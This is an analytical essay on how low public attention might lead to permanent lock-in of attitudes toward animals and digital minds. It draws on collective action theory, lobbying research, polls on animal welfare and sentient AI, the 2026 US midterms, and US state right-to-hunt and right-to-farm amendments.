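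However, an allocation doesn't determine what the owners will decide. Ten thousand independent owners might include some who care about animals, but nobody could do much about the others, because the defensive advantage that protects a sanctuary also protects a factory farm. It is also uncertain which animals would be there. In Tremlett's discussion thread, Tristan Katz argued that settlers would have good reasons to take ecosystems with them, partly to maintain atmospheres, while Aidan Kankyoku thought they were more likely to take factory farms.

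### A larger share or a larger chance

People who say that low salience favours incidental lock-in may mean one of two things. The share claim is that low salience makes incidental cases a larger share of all lock-ins. The chance claim is that it makes an incidental lock-in more likely to happen. The invented probabilities below show how much the two claims can diverge.

| | Deliberate lock-in | Incidental lock-in | Total | Incidental share |
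|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High salience** | 20% | 10% | 30% | 33% |
| **Low salience, accidents as common as before** | 2% | 10% | 12% | 83% |
| **Low salience, accidents more common** | 2% | 20% | 22% | 91% |
| **Low salience, accidents less common** | 2% | 5% | 7% | 71% |

The incidental share rises in every low-salience row because deliberate lock-in has become rare. In the last row, incidental lock-in is half as likely as it was under high salience, yet it still accounts for most of the remaining risk. Low salience could reduce incidental lock-in because negotiators are more likely to put a clause about animals into a treaty when animals are in the news. A hasty clause may then become permanent by accident, where a conference paying less attention to animals would have left the subject to national law.

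The share claim therefore needs little support beyond the argument that nobody will bother to lock in answers to these questions on purpose. The claim helps in deciding where to look for danger, but it is no evidence that neglect is dangerous.

The chance claim depends on attention making a difference. Let *s* be the chance that some very stable arrangement forms, and *f* the chance that it fixes an attitude to non-humans if nobody intervenes. Let *n* be the chance that someone raises the subject in time, and *e* the chance that raising it leads to a review or an exception that works. The chance of incidental lock-in is then *s* × *f* × (1 − *n* × *e*).

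Suppose *s* is 30 per cent, *f* is 50 per cent, and greater salience raises *n* from 10 to 80 per cent. If *e* is 50 per cent, the chance of incidental lock-in falls from about 14 to 9 per cent. If *e* is only 5 per cent, the chance barely falls, from 14.9 to 14.4 per cent.

There is some reason to think *e* could be high. MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless someone reauthorizes them, and thinks an advocate could get a useful clause about distant space resources into a treaty without much pushback. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, began under interim agreements. Its members started negotiating definitive ones five years later, and this temporary start helped bring in countries other than the United States. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution and law to lapse after 19 years, but Americans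 did not adopt the idea.

But Intelsat was a telecommunications project, whereas a treaty against coups is valuable largely because it doesn't come up for renewal. An expiry date would let conspirators plan for the treaty's end. Signatories would probably accept a narrow exception for animals much more readily than a general review. Finnveden and colleagues favour something similar in principle, an institution that resists every change except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Even then, a review helps only if the people conducting it might reach a different answer, and they won't if an earlier generation designed them to share the old one.

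### Estimates from the March 2026 debate

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the chance of incidental lock-in. The closest thing to one comes from the EA Forum's debate week, where participants discussed the wider question of whether AGI that goes well for humans will go well for animals. An answer to that question wouldn't show how likely lock-in is, because animals could fare badly even if nothing is locked in, or fare well even if people are permanently indifferent to them.

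Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a biologist who works on strategy at the Wild Animal Initiative, put the probability of a good outcome for animals at about 30 per cent. He counted AGI as going well for humans if they end up at least as well off as they are now. He set a higher bar for animals, whose balance of good and bad experiences must become clearly better than it is today and positive overall.

He reasoned that complete ignorance would suggest an even chance, but most of the considerations he found were discouraging. The average person today accepts factory farming and largely ignores suffering in the wild, and an AGI that serves humans well will probably have similar values. If those values became locked in, moral concern could not keep expanding to include more animals. He described indifference to animals as in some sense "a feature rather than a bug" of current alignment efforts, because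 an AI that faithfully reflects present-day values counts as a success.

The other 70 per cent is not Eckerström Liedholm's probability of incidental lock-in, because some of the good outcomes he describes could also involve lock-in. He sees two broad routes to a good outcome. In the first, values stay open and concern for animals keeps growing. In the second, decision-makers remain indifferent but animals benefit by accident, for instance because cultivated meat is cheaper. This second route is compatible with a permanent lock-in of indifference. He had spent only a few days on the post, and he said he would change his mind if he saw evidence that moral concern would keep expanding after AGI.

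In Tremlett's thread, the forecaster Peter Wildeford distinguished a causal reading of the debate statement from an evidential one. On the causal reading, whatever makes AGI go well for humans also makes it go well for animals. Wildeford doubted this. He worried that developers would align AGI mainly by having it imitate human values from around 2025, after which the fate of animals would depend on how human morality developed. On the evidential reading, the statement is about what we should expect for animals if we learn that things went well for humans, by whatever means. We would then expect rapid growth and perhaps a digital or spacefaring society, to which factory farming is poorly suited. Wildeford hedged between the two readings and ended up near the middle.

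The causal reading bears more directly on lock-in. In Wildeford's account, aligning AGI to the values of 2025 does not settle what happens to animals, because people can still change their minds. Something else would have to stop them, such as a permanent treaty or a generation of designed successors. The evidential reading is mostly about farming as a practice, and farms could disappear while the belief that animals don't matter persisted.

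Lock-in was more central to other participants' views. Katz gave a good outcome a 20 per cent chance. He expected that AGI would probably replace human decision-making and would then be about as likely to freeze current values as to reason beyond them. Dylan Richardson regarded value lock-in as a deadline for the farmed animal movement and did not expect the movement to resolve most issues in time. But Kankyoku and Dickens both put the chance of a good outcome at about 70 per cent. These estimates differ so widely, even among people who chose to spend time on the subject, that no single figure deserves much weight. They also cannot be applied to digital minds, because Tremlett chose the word "animals" to signal that the debate was not primarily about digital minds.

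### Rights for systems that feel nothing

Rules that are too generous to machines could also become permanent as a side effect. There are practical reasons to give AI systems rights whether or not they have experiences. MacAskill points out that corporations are legal persons, and that there may be an economic case for giving capable AI agents similar rights. Requiring companies to pay AI systems for their work could also help slow an intelligence explosion. If a permanent trade treaty included such rights, they would outlast the commercial or strategic reasons for granting them.

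Digital systems can multiply much faster than people, so if each had a vote, they would soon hold nearly all political power. They could also come to own most of the world's wealth. If they felt nothing, humans and animals would have given up most of the future for no one's benefit.

MacAskill thinks people are more likely to take digital rights too lightly, given humanity's track record, but he also warns that granting too many rights too early could make it harder to keep AI under control. Bostrom and Shulman propose a principle that avoids this problem in theory: two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functions and the same conscious experience, whatever they are made of. An enforcement system would need a test for conscious experience to apply this principle, and no accepted test exists.

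Public inattention may not protect against this error for long. MacAskill expects people to pay more attention to the treatment of digital beings as AI systems acquire stable personalities and learn to imitate particular people, including their users' loved ones. A user who talks every evening to a convincing copy of a dead parent will probably have strong views about its rights, whether or not it feels anything. If enough of these users lobbied legislators, they could win permanent rights for the copies before anyone knew whether the copies had experiences.

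## The view that low attention helps a small interested group

On a third view, low public attention makes deliberate lock-in easier, because a small group with a lot at stake can get the rules it wants while potential opponents are thinking about other things. A large poultry company, for example, can pay people to read every draft of a welfare bill, however little the public cares. The argument that nobody will bother to lock in the treatment of animals relies on everyone being equally inattentive.

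### Why small groups organize

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who share an interest will not necessarily act together to further it, contrary to a common assumption. In a large group, one person's contribution makes no noticeable difference, and that person will enjoy any success whether or not they helped. A rational, self-interested member therefore contributes nothing, even if the whole group agrees on the goal.

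Olson himself distinguishes three kinds of group, though people often summarize his argument as the advantage of concentrated benefits over diffuse costs. In a "privileged" group, at least one member gains enough to justify carrying out the whole effort alone. In an "intermediate" group, no member gains that much, but the group is small enough for members to notice who is shirking. A "latent" group is too large for anyone to notice, so it acts only if someone forces its members to contribute or rewards those who do.

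Suppose a ban on cages would cost four egg companies $25 million each, and $5 million of lobbying would defeat it. Any one of them could pay for all the lobbying and still save $20 million. Suppose also that 50 million people would each pay $4 to see hens out of cages. Together they value the ban at $200 million, twice what the companies would lose. But if a $5 million campaign for the ban would be certain to succeed, and each dollar adds equally to its chances, a $20 donation raises the chance of success by four in a million. To someone who values the ban at $4, that increase is worth less than a hundredth of a cent, so nobody gives and the ban fails.

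Olson argues that business lobbies were strong because most American trade associations were small. Of 421 in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. A large firm with an interest of its own is a "group of one" and can buy the lobbying it needs. This advantage applies only to narrow questions. Individual industries won tariffs and tax loopholes, but business as a whole, itself a latent group, failed to stop progressive taxation.

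Farming does not fit the theory neatly. Olson classed farmers as a latent group, and most early American farm organizations collapsed within a few years. The American Farm Bureau Federation lasted because it offered farmers something besides lobbying. After 1914, many states would fund a county agricultural adviser only where farmers had formed a local association, and members got priority for the adviser's time. Later, the Bureau's insurance companies and other businesses reserved many benefits for members. Membership rose from 163,000 in 1933 to 1,275,000 in 1947, and seems to have grown quickly even when the Bureau's policies were unpopular. A farmer who joins for the insurance therefore helps pay for a campaign against cage bans, regardless of their own view of cages.

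In the encyclopedia entry *collective action*, Olson (2008) adds that established groups can provide such rewards more easily than outsiders, which gives organized lobbying a "pro-establishment" tendency. Farmers have also become easier to organize. Boudreaux and Pritchard (1993), in *Rewriting the Constitution*, point out that a smaller number of farmers is easier to hold together, and that giant agribusinesses find it profitable to lobby for agriculture. The companies that build the most capable AI systems are few enough to organize without offering members separate benefits such as insurance.

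Olson ends with the "forgotten groups" who suffer in silence, such as migrant farm workers, who share urgent interests but have no lobby. Migrant workers could at least join a union, but hens can't organize or vote, so they depend on people who give money for others' benefit. Olson admits that his theory is not sufficient to explain such philanthropic lobbies. By the calculation above, a large animal welfare organization like the Humane Society of the United States should barely exist, yet it has put measures on ballots that alarmed farmers. The theory is therefore a better guide to what the industry will do than to how much opposition it will meet.

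### Quiet politics

Olson explains which groups organize, while the political scientist Pepper Culpepper focuses more on when they win. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, a chapter of a book on corporate takeovers, Culpepper (2010) writes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". The book compares the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. The four countries adopted different rules, but in each the managers of large firms got the rules they preferred, whichever party governed.

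A review of the book, *Quiet politics* (2011), explains that managers rely on their capacity to lobby and on the deference that legislators and reporters show to their expertise, both of which work well in committees. In 1997 a Dutch committee on corporate governance, chaired by a former chief executive and with no union members, issued forty recommendations, which companies largely ignored. Scholars of corporate finance treat this as a textbook failure of self-regulation, but Culpepper points out that managers kept their defences against takeovers, which was what they most wanted. A panel of egg producers could succeed in the same way by writing a voluntary welfare code that few farms follow but that makes a law seem unnecessary.

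This kind of influence fades once voters take an interest. When the energy company Enron collapsed, accountants' conflicts of interest stopped being a technical matter, and accounting firms lost much of their control over the rules. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, Culpepper (2021) judged quiet politics still "alive and well", although populist attacks on experts had made backroom deals harder to defend. Danish trade unions use the same methods as employers. Low attention therefore favours whoever has access to officials, which could include a welfare scientist they trust.

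Deference to expertise probably protects farmers less than it protected the managers Culpepper studied, because a photograph of a caged hen is easier to understand than takeover law. It could protect AI companies more, because whether a system has experiences is a technical question, and the companies employ many of the people who know how the systems work.

### Questions that never reach a vote

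A lobby has even less to do if nobody proposes a change. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) develop their 1962 idea that researchers who study only decisions miss half of how power is exercised. They define "nondecision-making" as limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures.

They also discuss a "rule of anticipated reactions". If a president sends Congress only bills it will like, all of them pass, and an observer may wrongly conclude that the president is in charge. Similarly, a legislator who expects the farm lobby to kill a bill on pig crates may never draft one, in which case the lobby gets its way without contacting anyone.

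From outside, a lobby keeping pig crates off the agenda looks the same as nobody minding them. Bachrach and Baratz address this by arguing that power requires a conflict of values. In one of their examples, a sentry points a gun at a soldier and orders him to halt. The soldier halts because he believes in obeying sentries, so the sentry has exercised no power. Similarly, if legislators sincerely think that pigs don't matter, the farm lobby has no power over them on that subject. To show that it does, a researcher would have to find a legislator who wanted to act and held back, or someone who tried to change the procedure. St. Louis Public Radio reported an attempt to change the procedure in Missouri, where state senators balked at a plan to bar citizens' ballot petitions as part of a farming amendment.

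AI companies could go further, because they decide through training what a digital mind says about itself. Unlike a pig, a digital mind might one day be able to argue its own case. But if its developer trains it never to raise the subject, users will hear no complaints and officials will have none to keep off the agenda.

### Why pay for something permanent?

So far the theory explains how an industry gets its way in a single year. An industry that can win quietly every year seems to need only inaction or an ordinary statute. Levinson and Sachs make a similar point about a coalition that wants its climate policy to survive a change of government. They describe four strategies and call a constitutional amendment the "least likely". The other three are trying to pass an unrepealable statute, tilting the election rules in the coalition's favour, and setting up a market in emissions permits whose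 owners would defend the policy.

Boudreaux and Pritchard ask when a lobby would seek a constitutional amendment rather than a statute. Amending the US Constitution normally requires the approval of two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and only 27 of more than 10,000 proposals have succeeded. The lobby has to pay for the campaign immediately, but the benefits arrive later. A court may interpret the new clause in a way the lobby did not expect, and the clause would then be very hard to repeal. The campaign also alerts opponents, who might not notice a favour written into a long statute on other subjects. According to Boudreaux and Pritchard, the choice depends largely on when the lobby expects opposition.

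| Opposition now | Opposition expected later | What the lobby does |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | Settles for a statute, which nobody will try to repeal |
| Strong | Strong | Probably cannot get an amendment, and may not get a statute |
| Weak | Strong | Seeks an amendment while it can |
| Strong | Weak | Waits, then seeks a statute |

A group that will struggle to stay together also has reason to want an amendment. The campaigners for Prohibition could not count on being around to defend a statute, whereas a trade union collects dues every year and can keep going back to the legislature. The Farm Bureau is more like the union, so it has little reason to seek an amendment unless it expects its opponents to grow stronger.

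A public campaign for a constitutional amendment could draw the attention that the lobby has so far avoided. *Farm Amendments and Oklahoma SQ 777* (Rausch and Rausch) records that Oklahoma's legislators passed a farming amendment by 85 votes to 7 and 39 to 6 in the two chambers. The voters then rejected it. But a ballot campaign can also attract little attention. The Durango Herald reported that North Dakota's Farm Bureau spent only $158,000 on an amendment that won two-thirds of the vote. Some state constitutions are also much easier to amend than the federal one, and an industry's opponents can take advantage of this too. Florida's constitution regulates the confinement of pregnant pigs, an example that *Strengthening State Constitutions* (Huber, 2024) uses to argue for stricter amendment procedures.

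The easiest way to lock in a policy may not involve a vote. In rough notes on what AI could mean for animal advocates, Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West warn that powerful groups who benefit from the status quo may try to enforce it as AI transforms society. They point to the US Department of Agriculture's instructions to buy surplus farm products, which can keep animal farming profitable even when demand falls. If AI systems enforced such a rule, farms might continue after people had stopped eating meat. Vaintrob and West had spent about two days on the subject and knew of no concrete opportunity to prevent such a lock-in. But their example fits the theory, since a purchasing rule matters a great deal to the sellers and hardly anyone else knows it exists.

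### Whether AI companies would want an answer

An AI company has some reason to want a permanent rule that its systems have no moral status. It can copy, edit and delete them at will, and legal protection could make any of these unlawful. Few people are pressing for such protection today, but more may as users become attached to AI companions. That would put the company in the third row of the table, with weak opposition now and strong opposition later.

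For now, though, vagueness probably suits most companies better than a permanent denial of legal status. The law already treats software as property, so companies keep control while the question stays open. They could not ask for a permanent denial without telling the public that the question was worth asking. A company that sells AI companions may not want to announce that they are mere objects. Another may want its AI agents to sign contracts or hold money, which a sweeping denial could prevent.

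Rapid technological change also makes permanent protection less valuable. Boudreaux and Pritchard observe that a constitutional monopoly on buggy whips would have been worth a fortune in 1890 and almost nothing in 1990. Suppose a clause saves a company 10 units a year. If there is a one-in-fifty chance each year that new technology makes the clause useless, its expected value is 500. If the chance is one in five, as it might be in a fast-moving industry, the value is only 50.

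The balance would shift if a court or legislature were about to rule against the companies. Even then, they might not act together, because a seller of companions and a seller of automated labour could want different outcomes. Culpepper notes that governments can play divided firms off against each other, but also finds that technology giants increasingly exert influence on their own. A company large enough to do this would not need its competitors' agreement.

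### When a challenger appears

If this view is right, attempts at entrenchment will follow the arrival of a challenger. Without one, an industry can rely on inaction. If the challenger already has wide public support, an attempt will probably fail. The dangerous period is in between, after the industry notices the threat but before the public does. In the earlier model of cost and threat, this is when the industry sees a higher chance of reversal but the cost of protection has not yet risen.

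Farm politics offers some early support. According to The Durango Herald, the North Dakota Farm Bureau pursued its amendment after the Humane Society had tried, two years earlier, to abolish fenced hunting preserves in the state. In Missouri, Farm Bureau president Blake Hurst defended a similar amendment by saying no other industry was "being challenged on as many fronts", as reported in the News Tribune's *Former lawmakers leading effort to oppose 'Right to Farm' amendment*. An opponent replied that Missouri's farmers had managed for two centuries without such protection. This fits the prediction well, since nobody was seriously challenging the farmers for most of that time.

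The prediction would be wrong if industries sought permanent protection just as often where nobody had challenged them. Testing this is hard because a challenger may alarm the industry and draw public attention at the same time. The most useful test would compare places where a challenge became news with places where only the industry noticed it. If the view is right, a small campaign for animals or digital minds could be riskier than a large one or none, because it may alarm companies without reaching the voters who would restrain them.

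## How much voters and governments attend to animals and digital minds

All three views assume that hardly anyone gives animals or digital minds much political attention. Polls mostly support this, but results depend heavily on the question asked. In British polls, the share of people who seem to treat animal welfare as a priority ranges from about one in a thousand to nearly one in three.

### Naming the most important issue

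The lowest figure comes from Ipsos' *Issues Index August 2026* (2026). Between 5 and 11 August, Ipsos asked 995 adults, "What would you say is the most important issue facing Britain today?" Immigration came first with 24 per cent, followed by the economy with 16. Five people named AI or technology, one named animal welfare, and nobody named farming. If 1 per cent of adults put animal welfare first, a sample this size would include about ten of them.

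The American results are similar. Gallup asks people to answer in their own words, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (Gallup, 2026). The table of answers for the spring and summer of 2026 in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* has no row for animals. Between March and October 2025, Gallup also surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries (Axios, *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's*, 2026). Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) lists the main concerns as the economy, work, governance and safety.

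These questions can understate concern for animals, because someone may care a great deal about hens and still think the economy matters more. Other polls let people choose several priorities. Humane Society International's *Political Animals* (2024) collects British examples, including two from 2023 by the polling companies YouGov and Focaldata. Platt's *New polling shows farm animal welfare is a mainstream political concern* describes a survey of 2,050 UK adults that Opinium ran for the Conservative Animal Welfare Foundation, a campaign group.

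| Question | Poll | Share choosing animals |
|---|---|---|
| The most important issue facing Britain | Ipsos, 2026 | 0.1% |
| The two policies that will most influence your vote | Focaldata, 2023 | 8.9% |
| The government's five highest priorities | Opinium | One in six |
| Your three most important causes | YouGov, 2023 | 32% |
| Whether it is important to protect farmed animals | Opinium | 87% |

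The last row measures opinion, because respondents can agree that hens matter without ranking them above anything else. The word "causes" in the YouGov question probably made people think of charities as well as elections. The Focaldata question is the most relevant to salience because it mentions voting, but it relies on people knowing what will sway their votes. If almost a tenth of the electorate really voted on animal cruelty, parties would presumably compete for those votes much harder than they do. Campaigners selected or paid for every figure in the table except the first.

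Some polls leave out animals. In January 2026, YouGov's *iNHouse Survey Results* (2026) let 2,121 British adults pick up to three issues from a list. The cost of living was the most common choice, at 54 per cent, and 5 per cent chose technology and AI. Animals were not on the list, so respondents who cared most about them had to pick something else or answer "none of these". Politicians who read only polls like this cannot learn how many voters care most about animals.

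### High support and little knowledge

Support for reform is much higher than these rankings suggest. In the Opinium survey, 70 per cent of people wanted stronger laws on farm animal welfare and 4 per cent opposed them. Among each party's voters, between 85 and 91 per cent thought it important to protect farmed animals. Forty-three per cent of people said they would be more likely to support a party committed to improving farm animal welfare, and another 43 per cent said this commitment would make no difference.

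*Political Animals*, an American study by Faunalytics, a research group that serves animal advocates, tried to measure the effect on votes more directly by having people choose between imaginary candidates with different food policies. Candidates who wanted stricter regulation to reduce the number of animals on factory farms could expect 61 per cent of the vote in a two-person race, if everything else was equal. None of the other seven proposals did better than having no new food policy. The 61 per cent is an upper estimate for a real election, where many voters would never hear about the policy and the candidates would differ in other ways. In another American survey, Faunalytics' *Public Support For Animal Protection In The United States*, people rated the importance of reducing animal suffering, relative to issues such as healthcare and climate change, at an average of 5.4 out of 10.

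People also know little about the subject. Only 14.5 per cent of those respondents felt very or extremely knowledgeable about which animals in the country suffer most. Half believed that the law protects most wild animals from inhumane hunting and trapping, and 27.5 per cent believed that strong laws protect farmed animals. Such beliefs could contribute to an incidental lock-in, since someone who thinks the law already protects animals has little reason to ask how a new treaty would affect them.

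In an Opinium survey in Britain, 55 per cent of respondents had never heard of farrowing crates, which confine sows around the time they give birth. After reading an explanation, 51 per cent wanted the law to ban them entirely. This suggests that many people would object to the crates if they knew about them, and Platt takes it as evidence that awareness leads to understanding. But respondents answered moments after reading about the practice, so we can't tell from the result whether they thought about it again later.

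### When voters have to decide

A referendum makes people consider a question they might otherwise ignore. In November 2018, about 63 per cent of California's voters approved Proposition 12, which set minimum space requirements for laying hens, breeding pigs and veal calves. It also banned the sale of eggs and meat from farms that did not meet these requirements, including farms in other states. In September 2022, about 63 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a constitutional amendment to end factory farming over 25 years and apply the same standards to imports. In November 2024, about 64 per cent of Denver's voters rejected a ban on slaughterhouses, which would have closed a lamb plant in the city.

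One explanation is that people will pay somewhat more for better treatment but won't vote to end a familiar practice or close a particular workplace. Californians could still buy eggs and pork after Proposition 12, whereas the Denver measure threatened the jobs of workers voters could see on the news. But three votes in such different places can't rule out other explanations, such as campaign spending or loyalty to local farmers. Campaigners also choose which measures to propose and where, so the results don't show what a typical electorate would do.

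A ballot result also does not show that voters care much about the question. Most Californians who voted on hens in 2018 would presumably have turned out anyway to choose a governor. The measure could therefore have won its 63 per cent majority even if voters gave the issue very little attention.

Attention would prevent incidental lock-in only if raising the subject led to change. A referendum raises the subject, but only one of these three changed the law. A clause letting later governments improve animal welfare might get more support than the Denver ban because it would require much less of people. Attention can also make lock-in more likely, as when North Dakotans voted to put farming rights in their constitution.

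### Opinions about sentient AI

The best evidence on public views of digital minds comes from the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of American adults, which the Sentience Institute, a research organization, began in 2021. That year, about 35 per cent of respondents thought robots or AI systems could ever be sentient. About 37 per cent supported legal rights for sentient ones, and 58 per cent supported a global ban on developing sentience in machines.

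These figures were higher than people who follow the subject had expected. The median predictions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, were 15 per cent for legal rights and 24 per cent for a ban. If well-informed people underestimate public concern this much, officials may too, and may conclude that nobody would object to a rule that ignores digital minds.

The Sentience Institute reports that by 2023 support for a ban on sentient AI had risen to 69 per cent, while support for giving such AI legal rights had barely changed, at 38 per cent. In the same survey, 71 per cent agreed that sentient AIs "deserve to be treated with respect". A fifth of respondents thought some AI systems were already sentient, and a tenth thought ChatGPT was.

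Someone can consistently support both a ban and legal rights, because they may want to prevent the creation of machines that can suffer and also protect any that exist. Others may support a ban because they fear competition from such machines, and would probably be less willing to protect them if a company built them anyway. People who agree on a ban could therefore want opposite things from a treaty.

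The questions on rights and respect also ask people to suppose that an AI is sentient, which most did not believe of any existing system, so the answers are even weaker evidence of salience than support for hens. *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, a study of whether people want the law to protect such systems, notes that surveys in the United States, Japan, China and Thailand generally find only a minority in favour of any legal rights for robots. People show more moral concern when researchers describe an AI as able to feel. *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* also reports that law professors favour general legal protection less for sentient AI than for animals or the environment. The professors' views may matter more than public opinion if legal experts write the first rules while the public isn't paying attention.

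Cheap online surveys may misrepresent public attitudes to AI. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared the nationally representative sample from the 2024 AIMS survey with a sample from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. The Prolific sample closely matched the census on age and sex, but its members' attitudes to AI differed substantially from those of the representative sample.

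### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

AI was an issue in the American elections of November 2026, but not a leading one. In an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults on 8–12 October, 35 per cent counted it among the most important issues for their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). In the same survey, 85 per cent said the same of the economy, 69 per cent of health care and 64 per cent of the war with Iran. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) also found these three at the top of voters' priorities. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reported that on election day about four in ten voters named the economy as the top issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy.

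The 35 per cent could have been thinking about a job, an electricity bill or a child who talks to a chatbot for hours. Other polls suggest what worried people. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a survey of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too quickly, and eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. The survey also covered innovation, the environment and competition with other countries as priorities. In a Quinnipiac poll that EconoTimes cites, 72 per cent opposed an AI data centre in their community. *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (PBS News, 2026) reported that concern about AI's environmental effects had grown over the previous year.

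None of these results concerns what people might owe to AI systems. This is weak evidence about voters, who can't express a view on a question they aren't asked. But pollsters tend to ask about what candidates and journalists are discussing, so the moral status of AI was probably at most a minor theme of the campaign.

This combination of high interest in AI and little interest in its moral status may be more dangerous than neglect of both. Public pressure makes it more likely that legislators will pass major AI laws soon, and those laws will have to define what an AI system is and who controls it. A law requiring permanent human control, for instance, could be a sensible safety measure but also prevent any later government from giving a sentient system the right to refuse a task. Voters who want human control might accept that outcome, but few have had reason to consider it.

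### Who is paying attention

Politicians may hear about animals far more often than the rankings suggest. In a PoliticsHome article, campaigners report that British politicians often describe inboxes full of emails about animal welfare. This is compatible with the Ipsos result. If one in a thousand voters in a constituency of 70,000 wrote once a month, their representative would receive 70 emails a month, or more than two a day. Those emails might not affect a treaty negotiation, since the senders would first have to know that the treaty concerned animals.

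Digital minds do not yet seem to have a comparable group of correspondents. Even AI in general seemed unimportant to many officials until recently. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that in April 2026, only 6 per cent of senior congressional staff put AI and data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters in the midterms. Six months later, 35 per cent of adults in the survey counted AI among their most important issues. Those adults could name as many issues as they liked, so the two figures don't measure how much attention grew. Still, many staff may have underestimated how much AI would matter to voters.

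People who had no opinion about AI policy may form one when a company wants to build a data centre next door. EconoTimes quotes Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, as saying that "AI faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". Attention to digital minds might spread in a similar way if a company shut down an AI companion that millions of people talk to every day. If a fifth of adults already thought in 2023 that some AI systems were sentient, such a shutdown could make digital minds a political issue within weeks.

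Support for digital minds might then shrink as people learned what protection would require. The 38 per cent who favoured legal rights in 2023 did not have to consider whether a sentient system could refuse to work or whether its owner would have to keep paying for its electricity. Denver's voters had to weigh the lamb plant's jobs against its animals, and most voted to keep it open.

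## Laws written to protect present practice from later change

American state legislators have written dozens of laws to entrench the treatment of animals and digital minds, so low salience has not stopped people from trying. Since 1996, 23 states have added a right to hunt and fish to their constitutions, and three have added a right to farm. At least eight states have banned meat grown from animal cells since 2024, and at least four have passed laws since 2022 that deny legal personhood to AI systems. Later voters or legislators could undo any of these laws, and a few will expire, so it matters how far supporters went to entrench them as well as how often they tried.

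### Hunting and fishing

Vermont has recognized a right to hunt and fish since 1777, but no other state did so until Alabama in 1996. By the end of 2024, 24 states had, according to Ballotpedia's *History of right to hunt and fish constitutional amendments*. Voters had approved 24 of 25 proposed amendments (Alabama's voted twice), often by four to one. Florida's amendment, which passed in 2024 with 67 per cent of the vote, says that hunting and fishing "shall be preserved forever as a public right" (quoted in News4JAX, 2024).

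The groups behind these amendments openly want them to last. The Congressional Sportsmen's Foundation's *Right to Hunt, Fish and Harvest Wildlife* describes the purpose as establishing the right "in perpetuity", so that hunting does not depend on public sentiment. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the main American gun owners' lobby, supplies states with model wording. Its lobbying arm, NRA-ILA (2007), urged them to be specific so that "activist judges" could not interpret the provisions "to mean nothing".

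Supporters often named a threat that had not yet arrived. Ballotpedia quotes Doug Jackson, a Tennessee state senator, who wanted protection from an anti-hunting "environment that doesn't exist today, but that could exist tomorrow". Supporters had reason to expect such a threat, because hunters were getting older on average and ballot initiatives to restrict hunting were becoming more common. Opposition in the Tennessee legislature was weak, since 91 of the 99 members of its lower house sponsored the amendment (Usman 2009, *The Game is Afoot*). Boudreaux and Pritchard expect a lobby to seek an amendment when opposition is weak but likely to grow, as it was here.

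In November 2026 Colorado became the second state to reject a constitutional right to hunt and fish, after Arizona in 2010. The amendment needed 55 per cent of the vote and won about 45, according to Outdoor News' *Colorado voters reject Amendment 83, the constitutional right to hunt and fish* (2026). It was the first such amendment that citizens had put on the ballot by petition; legislatures had proposed all the others. In Ballotpedia's *Colorado voters to decide on the first citizen initiative* (2026), the campaign's leader, Luke Hilgemann, says the aim was to have hunting and fishing "forever protected". As an example of the danger, he cited a proposal in Oregon to criminalize hunting, fishing and intentional injury to animals, which never reached the ballot.

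Ross (2026) reported in *Amendment 83* that the campaign for the Colorado measure had received at least $1.5 million from one conservative group. Fourteen Colorado organizations had joined forces against it in May, according to Culbertson (2026) in *Colorado Voters Reject Amendment 83*, a statement from the campaign group Wildlife for All. Arizona's measure had gone further than most, as it would have given the legislature sole authority over hunting rules and stopped citizens from changing them by initiative.

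The amendments that passed have had modest legal effects. In 2015 a Tennessee judge rejected commercial fishers' claim that the state's new right overrode limits on catching paddlefish, a vulnerable species. Wisconsin's Supreme Court held in 2004 that its amendment required only that restrictions on hunting be reasonable. In Florida, the ballot text included a statement that the state wildlife commission would keep its existing authority, according to the Florida Senate.

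A right-to-hunt amendment can influence decisions that never reach a court. Wildlife for All's *Understanding "Right to Hunt and Fish" Constitutional Amendments* (2026) reports that Nebraska's governor vetoed a bill to end mountain lion hunting, arguing that it might conflict with the state's 2012 amendment and invite lawsuits. The brief also says Florida's amendment overturned a lighting ordinance that protected sea turtles on Marco Island, but the headline of the news report it cites is about the city dropping a proposal.

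### Farming

Farmers have far more money at stake than hunters, yet only three states have a constitutional right to farm. One reason may be that farmers are already protected by ordinary statutes, which are easier to pass. All 50 states have right-to-farm statutes, which give a farm a defence when neighbours sue over nuisances, as Texas A&M AgriLife explains. A constitutional right is broader because it can also limit what the legislature may do. Rausch and Rausch give the results of all four statewide votes on a constitutional right to farm.

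| State | Yes vote | What the text does, or would have done |
|---|---|---|
| **North Dakota, 2012** | 66.9% | Bars laws that limit farmers' use of agricultural technology or "modern livestock production" |
| **Missouri, 2014** | 50.1% | Guarantees farming and ranching practices "forever", subject to certain local powers |
| **Oklahoma, 2016** | 39.7% | Required a compelling state interest for any new law that interfered with livestock procedures |
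| **Texas, 2023** | 79% | Protects generally accepted farming practices, with several exceptions |

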